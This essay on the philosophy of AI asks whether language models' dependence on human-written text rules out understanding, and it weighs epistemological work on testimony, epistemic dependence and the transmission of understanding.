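# Can a learner that depends on other people's texts understand? The argument from testimony and the argument from statistics

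## What is in dispute

A language model is a neural network that learns, from a very large body of text, to predict what text comes next. Almost everything it can say about medicine, law or physics comes from people who worked on those subjects and wrote about them. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether such a model can understand what it produces. Sceptics often call its expertise parasitic. In a neutral sense, parasitic expertise is competence in a subject that its holder owes to the words of others who investigated or practised it. Many people have it too by that definition, such as a history teacher who has never worked in an archive. One side of the dispute argues from this likeness between people and models, while the other holds that the likeness is superficial because a model relates to its texts only statistically.

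*ChatGPT and Other Language AIs Are Nothing without Humans* (Nelson, 2023) gave the charge its popular form. Nelson, then a postdoctoral fellow in the ethics of AI at the Georgia Institute of Technology, wrote the essay for The Conversation, and Scientific American reprinted it in August 2023. He described language models as "parasitic on human knowledge and labor", meaning the knowledge people put into the text a model learns from and the work of telling the model which of its answers are good. He pointed to a *Time* investigation of Kenyan workers, paid at most two dollars an hour, who spent thousands of hours labelling racist and violent writing so that ChatGPT would learn not to copy it.

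Nelson also tested ChatGPT on plot summaries. It made only a few mistakes about *The Lord of the Rings* but garbled *The Pirates of Penzance* and *The Left Hand of Darkness*. He concluded that a model needs human feedback on a topic as well as text about it, though the same pattern would appear if the model had been trained on fewer texts about the less famous works. Some of his other examples are out of date. He wrote that models cannot accurately summarise the plot of a film, but *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) already listed summarising among the tasks on which general models rival or beat specialised ones. His charge could still hold without these examples, because a system could summarise perfectly and owe all its skill to other people.

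The word "parasitic" had a narrower use long before chatbots. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad (1990) asked how the meaning of a formal symbol system could belong to the system itself, "rather than just parasitic on the meanings in our heads". By a symbol system he meant a set of tokens, such as marks on paper or states of a computer, that explicit rules combine and recombine based only on their shape. People can read the tokens as being about things, but the rules don't use that reading. Harnad compared such a system to a book, whose words have meaning because readers and writers give it to them. He drew on the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment in which a man who knows no Chinese follows rules for answering Chinese messages. His replies pass for a native speaker's, but he doesn't understand any of them. Harnad concluded that thinking cannot consist of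 symbol manipulation alone.

In 1990, Harnad's target was the rule-based AI of the time. He did not count neural networks as symbol systems, and he even proposed them as part of the remedy. A network could learn to pick out horses from sensory input, which would connect the symbol "horse" to horses without an interpreter's help. His argument therefore needs some adjustment before it applies to language models, which are neural networks but learn mostly from words. Harnad made that adjustment in *Language Writ Large* (2024). Grounding is whatever connects words or internal states to the things they are about, and he described verbal grounding as parasitic on sensorimotor grounding. Words that we learn through other words depend, in the end, on words that we learned by seeing and handling things. On his account, ChatGPT has no direct sensorimotor grounding.

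### Three kinds of dependence

Harnad asked where a system's meanings come from, while Nelson asked mainly who does the checking and the thinking. The same word covers both complaints, and they are easier to judge if we separate dependence on others for meaning, for warrant and for competence.

A speaker or machine depends on others for meaning when its words are about things only because other people use them that way. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, use the example of a photocopier. When a biographer writes "Shakespeare", the word refers to the poet, and it still does in every copy of the biography, even if a loose page blew into a faulty copier and nobody meant to copy it. They call the biographer's meaning basic and the copy's meaning derivative. New sentences can have derivative meaning too. If a simple program swaps the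 names in existing sentences, it might print "Barack Obama was born in 1564". The sentence is false and perhaps nobody ever wrote it, but it means something because its words and structure come from meaningful originals. A language model's output may get its meaning in the same way.

People borrow meaning as well. A schoolchild can refer to Shakespeare while knowing next to nothing about him, because a chain of speakers links her to people who knew him. But Lederman and Mahowald stipulate that only a being with beliefs, desires and intentions can produce basic meaning. The child has these, so her words can have basic meaning even though she borrowed the name. Whether a model has anything like them is a further question, and they think there is some evidence that it does.

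A learner depends on others for warrant when the justification for its claims comes from their work. Most people who believe that too much salt is bad for the heart have run no trial. If their belief is justified, it is because researchers did the work and doctors passed on the result. Nelson imagined training a model on seven sentences about bears. Four are ordinary remarks about fur, claws, noses and fish, and the other three all read "Bears are secretly robots". The model would favour the robot claim because it is the most frequent. In this sense a model's claims are only as well checked as the texts it learned from. But seven sentences give a learner almost nothing to set against the false claim, and a person whose every informant repeated that claim might believe it too. Real training text contains a great deal about bears and about robots, so a learner at least has material it could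 use to notice a conflict.

Dependence for competence means that the intelligence behind a performance belongs to someone else. Millière and Buckner give the example of a student who copies the answers to a test from a key found online. High marks would then be weak evidence of the student's ability. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine, now usually called Blockhead, that holds an intelligent conversation by looking up replies. A large and clever team wrote all the replies in advance, and most philosophers agree that the cleverness is the team's.

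Language models do sometimes behave like this. Lawsuits against OpenAI document long passages of copyrighted text that its models reproduced word for word. Experimenters have also found that neural networks can memorise millions of examples with randomly assigned labels, where there is no principle to learn. But *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) cites later work in which models produce text that appears nowhere in their training data, and measured limits on how much they can memorise. So a language model is not literally a Blockhead, but one has to find out case by case how much of a particular answer is recall.

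A learner can depend on others in one of these ways without depending on them in the rest. The student with the answer key may know what the answers mean. A historian who draws a new conclusion from parish registers relies for her evidence on the clerks who kept them, but the inference is her own. A critic who shows that a model has one kind of dependence therefore needs further argument to claim the others. The kinds of dependence also have different implications for understanding. Copying from a key, for example, means that the student's marks are no longer evidence of understanding, but it does not prove that the student lacks it.

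### How a language model learns

Training has two broad stages. In the first, pre-training, developers cut an enormous quantity of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. (GPT-4 splits "metaphysics" into three.) The network consists of layers of simple units with a numerical weight on each connection. For any run of tokens it computes a probability for every possible next token:

P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

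The weights start out random, so the first predictions are no better than chance. If the text reads "The cat is on the mat" and the network has seen all but the last word, an algorithm compares its prediction with "mat" and adjusts the weights slightly to make "mat" more probable there. Billions of such steps, on text that often runs to trillions of words, produce what developers call a base model. It can continue almost any text plausibly, but it does not reliably follow instructions, and the prediction task does not give it a preference for true statements over false ones.

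Post-training turns the base model into something that people can use. Developers first train it further on examples of requests with suitable replies. Then they usually apply reinforcement learning, which scores the model's own attempts and makes the better ones more likely. In the version that uses human feedback, workers rank several replies to the same request by how helpful, honest and harmless they are. A second network, the reward model, learns from these rankings to score any reply. The language model then generates replies, the reward model scores them, and the language model's weights are adjusted to make high-scoring replies more likely. Much of the hidden labour that Nelson describes is done at this stage.

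Developers train the most advanced models further, again with reinforcement learning, to write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. For many problems in mathematics and programming, a computer can check the result, so no person has to judge each attempt. Many models also learn from images. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes an internal feature of one of Anthropic's models that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures.

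Models now learn only partly from other people's texts. People still shape the process, since they took the photographs, set the problems and decided what should count as success. But a model that reaches a solution through its own scored attempts does not get that solution from a text in the way that it gets the date of Shakespeare's birth from one. Arguments that start from dependence on text therefore apply better to base models than to current systems.

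Other people's words also reach a model after training. Its weights normally stay fixed while it is in use, but a user can paste in a document and the model can work from it. This is closer than training to what we ordinarily mean by being told something.

### Knowledge, understanding and the two arguments

Philosophers use the word "testimony" for anything told, in speech or writing, that someone else can learn from, not only evidence given in court. A textbook is testimony, and so are a stranger's directions to the station.

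Propositional knowledge is knowing that something is so, and it is what testimony can most clearly provide. A child can come to know that most coasts have two high tides a day as soon as her teacher tells her. Explanatory understanding is grasping why something is so, including how the explanation connects to what it explains. A child who understands the tides in this way can say roughly what would happen if the moon were further away. Beckmann and Queloz find wide agreement among philosophers that understanding involves grasping connections and that accumulating facts is no substitute. Semantic understanding is grasping what words and sentences mean. The child needs some of it to learn anything from her teacher's sentence, but she can understand the sentence completely without knowing why there are two tides.

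A model could do well on one of these and badly on another, so the question "does it understand?" has no single answer until we say which kind we mean. None of the three definitions mentions consciousness. Harnad holds that understanding a sentence also feels like something, but we can ask whether a system grasps a meaning or an explanation without first settling whether it feels anything.

The argument from testimony is that depending on other people's words cannot rule out understanding in a model, since it does not rule it out in people. The argument from statistics is that what a system learns statistically from text cannot amount to understanding, however good its answers are.

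Researchers have split almost evenly on this question. Mitchell and Krakauer (2022), in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, report a survey from that year of people working on language processing. Of 480 respondents, 51% agreed and 49% disagreed that some model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, understand language in a non-trivial sense. The question was about semantic understanding and what is possible in principle, so a respondent could agree and still think that no existing model understood language.

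The argument from testimony is limited in the same way, since it shows at most that dependence on others' words does not by itself rule out understanding. A student and a photocopier can both depend entirely on a textbook's author for what they produce, yet the student may understand the book and the photocopier does not. The fact that a model shares this dependence with people therefore leaves open whether it is more like the student or the photocopier. Going further requires evidence about the model itself, such as how it handles problems that its texts do not contain or what structure it developed in training. The argument from statistics, if it is sound, would make much of that evidence irrelevant, because statistical learning could not amount to understanding whatever the results. If it fails, sceptics lose a proof that models cannot understand, but defenders still have to show that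 they do.

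## The argument from testimony: most human knowledge is second-hand

The argument from testimony starts from the fact that each person has checked little of what they know. The philosopher C. A. J. Coady made the case at length in his book *Testimony* (1992), when most philosophers wrote about perception, memory and reasoning and ignored what people tell one another. Caraway (1994), in a review of the book, reports the two causes Coady gave for this neglect. Descartes and Locke had asked what a lone thinker could establish, and philosophers associated testimony with medieval deference to authority. Coady found that the sciences depend on testimony as much as everyday life does. Psychologists and doctors rely on what their subjects say about themselves, and researchers in every field build on results that others report. He opened the book with a trip to Amsterdam to show how much a traveller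 takes on trust. Pigden, in his *Review of Coady, C.A. J. Testimony*, adds that without other people's word we would not know who our parents are, or even our passport numbers.

A date of birth shows how far back the dependence can go. Suppose a woman knows that she was born on 3 May 1990. She can't remember her birth, so she relies on her passport, and the passport office took the date from her birth certificate. The registrar who filled in the certificate wasn't at the birth and relied on a parent or on a notice from the hospital. The midwife who sent the notice saw the birth, but she knew the date from a calendar, which is also other people's work. The woman could compare her passport with her certificate, but their agreement would be weak evidence because both go back to the same report. A doctor could estimate her age from her teeth and bones, but not to the day, and she would then be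 trusting the doctor.

A person learns her birthday from other people, yet hardly anyone concludes that she doesn't know it. Robin K. Hill, a computer scientist who discusses this example in Communications of the ACM, points out that teaching is also testimony, and that we would be reluctant to reject it as a source of knowledge.

### Results that no author can vouch for

*Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985) describes how a layman, B, relies on an expert, A: B has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe that p. B may never have done the inquiry that supports p. He may lack the talent to do it, and he may be unable to judge A's evidence or even follow it. Hardwig gave himself as an example. He believed that relativity physics is correct, but after struggling with first-year calculus he doubted that he could ever grasp the evidence. He still thought his belief was rational,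 since otherwise people would become less rational as their culture came to know more. He also argued that experts are no less dependent on others than laymen are.

He then turned to a particle physics article with 99 authors. One of them, William Bugg, explained how they had done the experiment. Building and improving the equipment took about fifty person-years, and some fifty physicists spent perhaps another fifty collecting data. Five groups in different regions divided the analysis. They examined more than two million pictures, measured 300,000 interesting events and isolated the 47 they were looking for. One group of forty people spent about sixty person-years on roughly a third of the data. Many of the authors did not know how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in the article. All 99 were experimentalists, so none of them could have made the changes to theory that the result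 might require.

Hardwig described the general structure with five people. A and B each establish one fact. C accepts A's fact on A's word and infers something further from it. D accepts B's fact and C's conclusion on their word and draws a final conclusion from the two together. E believes D. If this is the only way to reach the final conclusion, nobody who holds it has all the evidence for it. Hardwig thought we could say either that D and E know the conclusion "vicariously", without having the evidence and perhaps without fully understanding it, or that the community of five knows it and no single member can say "I know". He thought philosophers might find the second easier to accept.

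If individuals can know things vicariously, then lacking the evidence does not disqualify a language model from knowing them. If only communities can know such things, then neither the model nor the physicist knows them individually. A critic who wants to treat the two differently has to find some other difference between them.

### Earned trust and default trust

Philosophers mostly agree that testimony gives us knowledge, but they disagree about what a hearer needs to be justified in believing what she hears. David Hume, whose views are the usual starting point for the sceptical side, wrote that no kind of reasoning is "more common, more useful, and even necessary to human life" than reasoning from testimony, a remark that Gelfert (2018), in *Testimony*, cites as common ground.

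Followers of Hume hold that a hearer is justified in believing testimony only if she has positive reasons to think it reliable, and those reasons must not themselves rest on testimony. She must also have no good reason to doubt it. Philosophers call this view reductionism because it reduces the justification we get from testimony to that from perception, memory and inference. O'Brien (2020), in *Humeanism and the epistemology of testimony*, lists about a dozen writers who read Hume this way. The motive is to avoid gullibility, since it seems wrong that a reader may believe a random blogger merely because she knows nothing against him.

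Coady replied that we cannot have the required reasons. Hume said that we trust testimony because we have found that it usually matches the facts. If "we" means people collectively, the argument is circular, because each of us knows about other people's experience only from their reports. If it means each person individually, that person's own experience is far too limited. J. L. Mackie tried to repair the argument with an "autonomous knower", who relies on a witness only after checking the witness's credibility. Coady answered that nobody does that much checking. He also thought that the checks themselves depend on testimony. To check a report we must understand it, so we need a public language, and Coady held that nobody can understand a public language without treating many of the reports made in it as true.

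On a more modest reductionism, a hearer needs only reasons to trust this speaker on this occasion. For example, you may have visited a friend's house often enough to know that he tells the truth about his pets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describes two difficulties for this version. We seem justified in believing a stranger who gives us directions in a foreign town, although we know almost nothing about him. And three-year-olds learn from their parents long before they could have gathered evidence that their parents are reliable.

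The opposing view descends from Thomas Reid, Hume's Scottish contemporary. It holds that a hearer may believe what she is told unless she has good reason not to. Reid compared testimony with perception, which we trust without first proving that our eyes are reliable. He thought people are naturally disposed to tell the truth and to believe what others say, and that they have some sense of when not to trust a speaker. The standard objection is that this view permits beliefs it shouldn't. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey imagines someone who sees aliens drop a notebook, which appears to contain a report in English that tigers have eaten some of the aliens' friends. The finder has no reason to doubt the report, but she has no reason to believe it either, and believing it seems irrational.

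Whether a language model's claims are justified depends on which side is right. If Hume's side is right, they lack justification, because a learner that has had only text has no reasons independent of text, though by the same standard a three-year-old's beliefs seem to lack it too. Reid's side sets a lower standard, but some of its members add that a hearer must stay alert to signs of error. One hybrid view requires positive reasons from adults but not from small children. A defender of models therefore cannot settle the matter by citing Reid, and would have to show that a model responds to signs of error in something like the way a sensible hearer does.

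Lackey also gives the example of Stella, a creationist who teaches nine- and ten-year-olds. Stella has read the textbooks on evolution but does not believe them. In a biology lesson, she tells her class that *Homo sapiens* evolved from *Homo erectus*, and the children believe her. Lackey concludes that the children come to know this, although Stella does not. If that is right, people can gain knowledge from a speaker who lacks it, and the common picture of testimony as handing over something the speaker already has is wrong.

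Stella's case helps to explain how a model could learn from text copied or compiled by people who didn't believe it. It also weakens the popular argument that chatbots must know the true things people learn from them every day, because the children learn true things from Stella even though she doesn't believe what she teaches.

### The argument in steps

With this background the argument from testimony can be stated in six steps:

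1. People owe much of what they know to the words of others, and have not checked it for themselves.
2. Some people who depend on others' words for a subject nevertheless understand that subject.
3. If such dependence excluded understanding by itself, nobody who depended on others in this way would understand.
4. So such dependence does not by itself exclude understanding.
5. A language model's dependence on others' words is not relevantly different.
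6. So a model's dependence on others' words does not by itself exclude understanding in the model.

Strictly, step 2 needs only one such person, and the argument does not logically require the word "much" in step 1. The word makes it harder to object that what we have only on others' word is not knowledge at all. Coady called this objection the puritan response and attributed it to Plato and R. G. Collingwood. Anyone who accepts it must also accept that she knows almost no history or science and does not know her own date of birth.

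The argument is easier to escape when it concerns understanding rather than knowledge. Someone could grant that we know a great deal at second hand but insist that we understand very little of it. Hardwig himself asked whether a layman who learns from an eminent physicist that a quark is a fundamental particle could know this without any notion of what a quark is. If so, testimony can give someone knowledge without even semantic understanding, and step 1 does not support step 2.

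Step 2 needs its own supporting examples. A doctor who has run none of the trials behind her advice can still explain why a patient with kidney disease should avoid certain drugs, and can work out what to do in unusual cases. It is hard to deny that she understands. Philosophers disagree about whether her teachers' words gave her this understanding or she had to build it herself, but step 2 holds in either case.

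Most of the dispute is about step 5. Its premise is only that a model's dependence on others is of the same sort as a person's. The model need not reason well, have beliefs or resemble a person in any other respect, so a critic can accept all six steps and still deny that any model understands.

### From people to language models

In *On eavesdropping octopuses and stochastic parrots*, Gomes and Shyam (2024) defend a similar argument about knowledge rather than understanding. They criticize a thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, in which two people on separate desert islands talk through an underwater cable. A brilliant octopus that has never seen the surface taps the cable and learns to predict their replies. Bender and Koller hold that the octopus could never understand what the messages mean. Gomes and Shyam think this view rests on the idea that knowledge of the world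 requires direct acquaintance with it, and they reject that idea, drawing on the philosopher Alexander Bird's book *Knowing Science* (2023).

Bird holds that evidence is knowledge that someone uses in a successful inference to further knowledge. It need not come from that person's own senses. Kepler inferred from Tycho Brahe's observations that planets travel in ellipses, and Newton inferred from Kepler's laws that an inverse-square force acts on them. Newton's evidence therefore included conclusions that Kepler had inferred. People can keep knowledge after forgetting the experience through which they gained it. Bird remembers that lead melts at 327.5 °C but not what he saw or heard when he learned it. He also describes a robotic science in which instruments and programs do everything that human senses now do.

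On this basis, Gomes and Shyam ask how the octopus's access to the surface differs in kind from our access to quarks or viruses. Nobody perceives a quark unaided. Physicists look at numbers and graphs, and rely on a long series of earlier results to interpret them. Given enough time, and islanders who reported truthfully on many subjects, the octopus might come to know about the surface. They limit the claim to knowledge that declarative sentences can express, and concede that a language model does not know how to ride a bicycle.

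The comparison with quarks is persuasive against anyone who demands direct acquaintance with every object of knowledge, but less so against someone who demands it for at least some of them. A physicist cannot see a quark, but she can see the screen, and she learned what "number" and "graph" mean in a world she could also touch. The octopus perceives the pulses in the cable but has no independent experience of anything the islanders talk about.

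Gomes and Shyam also argue that models know things. They define knowledge as justified true belief, and allow that a model believes a proposition if it answers repeated questions about it consistently. They argue that the belief is justified because people train the model on texts that contain knowledge, which reliably connects its internal states to facts. They add that AI systems have taught people new things about Go, chess and protein folding, and that people used this information as evidence for further knowledge. Since they hold that evidence is knowledge, Gomes and Shyam conclude that the information was already knowledge.

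That last inference doesn't follow. Stella's pupils can use what she tells them as evidence in later lessons, but this doesn't show that Stella knew it. Bird's account requires only the person drawing the inference to know the premise, and the human Go players do. The appeal to reliability is better, but reliability has to be measured, because training texts contain errors as well as knowledge and a model may be reliable on one topic and not on another.

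Hill is more doubtful about belief. In her view a chatbot does not "keep track" of information about the world, so she asks whether a machine has some other way to commit itself to a proposition. She is closer to Gomes and Shyam on justification, because she thinks the agreement of many contributors does seem to justify a claim. Part of this disagreement comes from the word "knowledge". Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, compared philosophers' standard definitions of knowledge with its use in research on language models, and found inconsistencies and gaps. Whether a model knows something may therefore depend on the definition used.

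### Objection: people have first-hand experience to judge by

Someone who reads a travel guide has walked down streets, eaten in restaurants and sometimes found a guide to be wrong. She brings this experience to whatever she reads next. A learner that has only had text can only compare one text with another, so it seems to depend on other people's texts more deeply than she does, and step 5 looks false.

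Coady replies that no first-hand base is free of testimony. Perception, memory, testimony and inference all contribute to one another. A nurse sees that a rash is measles partly because other people taught her what measles looks like. Testimony can also overrule observation, as when friends convince a feverish man that he was hallucinating. And one report can give us reason to reject another without any observation of our own. Most readers can judge most disagreements about the distant past only by weighing some accounts against others.

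This reply succeeds against the idea of a pure base, but experience still matters. Coady himself put perception at the centre of the four sources. Experience lets the traveller catch mistakes that all her guidebooks share.

An example from Pigden's review complicates this contrast. He imagines brains in vats, all connected since birth to the same computer-generated world. They sincerely tell each other where the fruit trees are, and when they "go" to look, the trees seem to be there. Their reports match their experience but are false, because there are no trees. Pigden aimed the example at Coady, who had argued that testimony could not be mostly false among people who understand one another. It also shows that checking testimony against experience does not guarantee that the testimony is true, since the experience may be misleading in the same way.

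The objection establishes a difference in warrant. A text-only learner has fewer ways than a person to discover that it is wrong about everyday matters, though it is not much worse off than most readers on the causes of the Thirty Years' War. This is a reason to trust the learner less on some subjects, but it does not show that the learner cannot understand. A critic might instead claim that the learner cannot know what its words are about without experience. That is a claim about meaning, and comparing warrant does not answer it. The objection is also weaker against current models, which do not learn from text alone.

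### Objection: nobody tells a model anything

When a friend tells you that the ice-cream shop is open, you take her to be informing you. According to the assurance view, which some philosophers hold, your belief is justified because she gives you her word and you accept it. On this view, she intends you to gain a reason for believing what she says, and to gain it by recognising that intention. In pre-training, nobody addresses the network or gives it their word. It receives novels, forged letters and physics textbooks alike as text to predict.

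Lackey's eavesdropper is a good reply to the first half of this. Evelyn overhears your friend, who doesn't know she is listening. She knows as much about your friend as you do and is just as good at judging what people say. Your friend gave her no assurance, but it is hard to see why her belief that the shop is open is any worse than yours. Small children are another counterexample. The assurance view requires a hearer to think about what the speaker intends her to think. Psychologists find that most children can't do this until they are five or six, but they learn from their parents well before that.

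Historians, too, learn from documents that nobody addressed to them, such as a merchant's private account book that records the price of wool in 1450. On Coady's definition, testimony is directed to people who need evidence on the matter, so the book may not count as testimony to a historian. The argument still holds, because its premises are about dependence on others' words, whether or not those words were meant for the learner.

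The complaint that a model absorbs true and false text alike is harder to answer. Lackey describes a man, Quinn, who is so infatuated with his friend Kevin that he would believe anything Kevin said. Kevin tells Quinn, truthfully, that he is moving to Brooklyn. Quinn believes it, but he would have believed it despite overwhelming evidence that Kevin was joking, so Lackey argues that Quinn does not know it. A pre-trained network might seem to be an extreme case of the same problem, since pre-training gives it no preference for true sentences.

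But predicting a text is different from believing it. A network that has to continue both detective stories and street directories will predict better if it treats them differently, because different things follow an address in each. The same is true of a conspiracy website and a medical journal. Quinn makes no such distinctions. Post-training can then favour answers like the journal's over answers like the website's. None of this guarantees that a particular model will give up a claim when the evidence contradicts it. Experimenters can test whether it does, and a model that fails on some topic has the same defect as Quinn on that topic.

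### Objection: someone must have looked

The premise of the last objection comes from Hardwig himself, who wrote that a chain of appeals to authority is sound only if it ends with someone who has the evidence. We cannot establish how far away the sun is by asking what people believe about it. At some point an astronomer had to take measurements. People can gather such evidence themselves but a learner confined to text cannot, which seems to be what critics mean when they call its expertise parasitic.

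A world containing only learners who depend on other people's texts would have no astronomy for them to learn. But Hardwig's requirement applies to the chain as a whole, so not every member needs to have made observations. His own example depends on this, since E does nothing except believe D. Most people are late links in nearly all the chains they belong to. If being a late link excluded understanding, a theorist who had never used a telescope could not understand the orbit of Mars. Kepler himself relied on Brahe's observations in his work on that orbit. He could have made his own, but that doesn't seem to be what made him understand it.

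Testimony is riskier when it passes through a long chain. Coady discusses an old puzzle from Locke, who thought that a report must become less reliable each time someone passes it on, so that knowledge of history would eventually disappear. Written records slow this loss because readers can often go back to an early copy. The risk is greater for a model that learns partly from other models' output. If one model invents a result and others repeat it, the claim may have a long, well-attested chain behind it even though nobody at the start had evidence. Invented quotations and citations that lead only to other citations have misled people in the same way. The remedy in both cases is to trace the claim back to someone who had the evidence, and a learner that cannot do this must rely on others to do it.

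## Whether understanding can be handed over in words

A medical student can learn from one sentence in a lecture that a certain painkiller is dangerous for people with kidney disease, but it is less obvious that the sentence could also make her understand why. The most convincing examples in the argument from testimony, such as learning a date of birth, are examples of knowledge. Many epistemologists (philosophers who study knowledge) hold that a speaker cannot pass on understanding the way she passes on a fact. If they are right, a sceptic about language models could accept everything in the last section about second-hand knowledge and still object that a model learns only facts from texts.

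Hazlett's *Understanding and Testimony* surveys the arguments for what he calls testimonial understanding pessimism, the view that testimony cannot transmit understanding in the same sense in which it can transmit propositional knowledge. Optimists say that it can. Both sides assume that testimony transmits propositional knowledge in some way and ask whether it transmits understanding in that way too. A pessimist therefore must show more than that hearers have to do some work before they understand. If hearers have to do the same work before they know, testimony transmits both in the same way and pessimism is false.

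The view goes back at least to Plato. In the *Theaetetus*, a jury hears about a crime that only an eyewitness could know about, and reaches the right verdict on hearsay. According to the dialogue, the jurors do not have *epistēmē*. The usual translation is "knowledge", but some scholars prefer "understanding", partly because nearly everyone now accepts that hearsay can give us knowledge. Hazlett remarks that philosophers have given up the ideal of relying on nobody else for knowledge, but that the ideal survives for understanding.

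### The pessimists' case

In baseball, a pitcher sometimes deliberately throws four balls out of the batter's reach, which lets the batter walk to first base. A novice asks why the pitcher would help the other team. An expert replies that this batter hits very well, that the next one hits badly, and that the pitcher needs only one more out to end the inning. Boyd (2017), in *Testifying Understanding*, uses this example to show why pessimism is attractive. The novice now knows these facts, but he still has to put them together, and it seems the expert can't do this for him.

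Linda Zagzebski, whom Boyd quotes, holds that nobody can give understanding to another person except indirectly, when a good teacher manages to "recreate the conditions that produce understanding" and hopes that the student will acquire it too. *Transmitting Understanding and Know-How* (Grimm 2019) discusses a similar argument by the classicist Myles Burnyeat. Burnyeat points out that a pupil can learn from his teacher that certain statements prove a theorem. The pupil may be fully justified in believing this without seeing how the proof works, which he can only do for himself.

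Talk of "seeing" and "grasping" is metaphorical, and Alison Hills has done most to replace it with something definite. Suppose that q is the reason why p. According to Hills, someone who understands why p believes both p and that q is why p. In the right circumstances she can also do six things:

1. follow someone else's explanation of why p;
2. explain why p in her own words;
3. conclude from q that p, or that p is probable;
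4. draw the corresponding conclusion in a similar case, where something like q holds;
5. give q as the explanation when she learns that p;
6. give the right explanation in a similar case, where something like p has happened.

Hills thinks abilities of this kind come from practice. Hardly anyone learns to swim from a textbook, and she holds that testimony alone is not normally enough for understanding either. Her claim is more cautious than Zagzebski's because it leaves room for exceptions.

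In the best-known example, Duncan Pritchard imagines that his house has burned down because of faulty wiring, and that he understands why. When his young son asks what happened, Pritchard tells him that it was the wiring. The boy has no idea how faulty wiring could start a fire. He trusts his father, who is right, so he seems to know the cause, but we would hardly say that he understands why the house burned down. He can manage the fifth ability on Hills's list by repeating what he heard, but not the fourth or the sixth, because he has nothing to apply to another house. Pritchard (2014), in *Knowledge and Understanding*, concludes that understanding cannot simply be knowledge of causes, since a person can know the cause without understanding.

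Hazlett is less sure what the example proves about the words "know" and "understand". In ordinary speech, the boy could say that he knows it was the wiring but doesn't really know why the house burned down. He could also say that he understands why it burned down (the wiring) but doesn't get how the fire started. Either way, he still lacks something, and pessimists can ask whether his father's words could ever supply it.

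### Achievement and the feeling of insight

One argument for pessimism starts from the idea that understanding is to the learner's credit. Hazlett sets it out like this:

1. Understanding is an intellectual achievement.
2. Nothing that we have by testimony is an intellectual achievement.
3. So we cannot have understanding by testimony.

Pritchard distinguishes weak achievements from strong ones. A weak achievement is any success due to ability, while a strong one also involves overcoming a significant obstacle or using a significant level of ability. He thinks that knowledge requires a weak achievement at most and that understanding requires a strong one. For example, a tourist in Chicago who asks the first adult she meets for directions to the Sears Tower comes to know where it is, but the passer-by deserves most of the credit. According to Carter and Gordon, in *On Pritchard, Objectual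 Understanding and the Value Problem*, Pritchard means the distinction to show why understanding has a special value that knowledge lacks.

Boyd attacks the first premise with cases of easy understanding. Someone who has never played the early video game Pong can learn how from a single instruction, which is to move the paddle so that it hits the square. In Hazlett's example, a person comes home to a shredded pillow, finds the dog chewing a scrap of it, and understands at once why the pillow is in pieces, without having to overcome any obstacle. Lawler (2018), in *Understanding why, knowing why, and cognitive achievements*, likewise argues against Pritchard that grasping a very simple causal connection is not a strong achievement.

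A pessimist could reply that these cases are too trivial to count as understanding. Boyd therefore adds a second category, understanding that is easy for a particular person because of what she has already learned. For example, a trainer tells a boxer who has fought right-handers for years that left-handers are just the same, except that she must counter their left instead of their right. That may be all she needs, though a beginner would get little from it. Pritchard himself counts a long putt by Tiger Woods as a strong achievement because it uses a great deal of skill, even though Woods finds it easy. By the same standard, the boxer's understanding is a strong achievement, even though she gained it from one remark. If ease disqualified her understanding, people would become less able to gain new understanding as they became more expert, which is hard to believe.

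In reply to the second premise, Hazlett argues that knowledge from testimony also takes work. The hearer must have the concepts the speaker uses to state the claim, work out what the speaker means, and do whatever a sensible hearer does to judge whether the speaker is reliable and sincere. Grimm gives an example of the first requirement. If a linguist tells you that phonemes can take variant allophones, and you have never met either term, you may come to know that the sentence is true without yet knowing what it means.

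This reduces the difference a little, but one kind of work might produce knowledge and another kind understanding. Morita (2024) identifies such a difference in *Irreducibility of Understanding-Why to Knowledge of Cause*. His topic is whether understanding why is a kind of knowledge, not testimony, but his point also helps the pessimists. Alice reads in a chemistry textbook that ammonia is polar (one side of its molecule carries a slight negative charge) because the molecule is shaped like a pyramid. She has checked that the book is reliable, so she knows the cause. But she can't say what would happen if the molecule were a flat triangle with the nitrogen in the middle. Bob, who has read the same book and has the same background knowledge, can see that the charges would balance.

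Alice gained her knowledge by using her ability to judge sources. That ability had nothing to do with molecules, and unlike Bob, she gained no new ability to reason about them. The three kinds of labour that Hazlett lists all go into accepting a claim, so a hearer could do all of them well and, like Alice, still be no better at reasoning about the subject. Morita admits that his example leaves a puzzle, because if Alice and Bob had the same book and the same prior knowledge, they must have differed in some ability before they opened it. He does not say what that ability was.

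The other argument appeals to experience. Most people recognise the moment when something puzzling suddenly makes sense. Pessimists might reason as follows:

1. Understanding requires a sense of understanding.
2. Testimony cannot transmit feelings, including this one.
3. So testimony cannot transmit understanding.

Hazlett shows that the conclusion doesn't follow. Knowing that whales are mammals requires the concept of a mammal. Testimony can't transmit that concept, but once a child has it, a teacher can tell the child that whales are mammals. So testimony can transmit something without transmitting everything that thing requires. The first premise, that understanding requires a certain feeling, is also doubtful. When a driver whose car lurches and strains suddenly realises that the parking brake is on, he has the feeling because he has understood. In easy cases like the chewed pillow, people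 understand without any such feeling.

### Is understanding an ability?

Hills's list suggests a better argument. If understanding consists at least partly of abilities, and testimony cannot transmit abilities, then testimony cannot transmit understanding. Malfatti illustrates the second premise in *Can Testimony Generate Understanding?* (2019). A player on the bench can follow and believe everything a coach says about how to take a penalty kick, but to learn how to score he has to get up and kick the ball.

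Hazlett objects mainly to the first premise. He thinks the abilities are consequences of understanding and need not be part of it. For example, you can predict what a cut in emissions would do because you understand why the climate is warming. He may be right, but this has little effect on how we judge whether someone understands. If the abilities reliably follow from understanding, a person who lacks them probably lacks understanding too.

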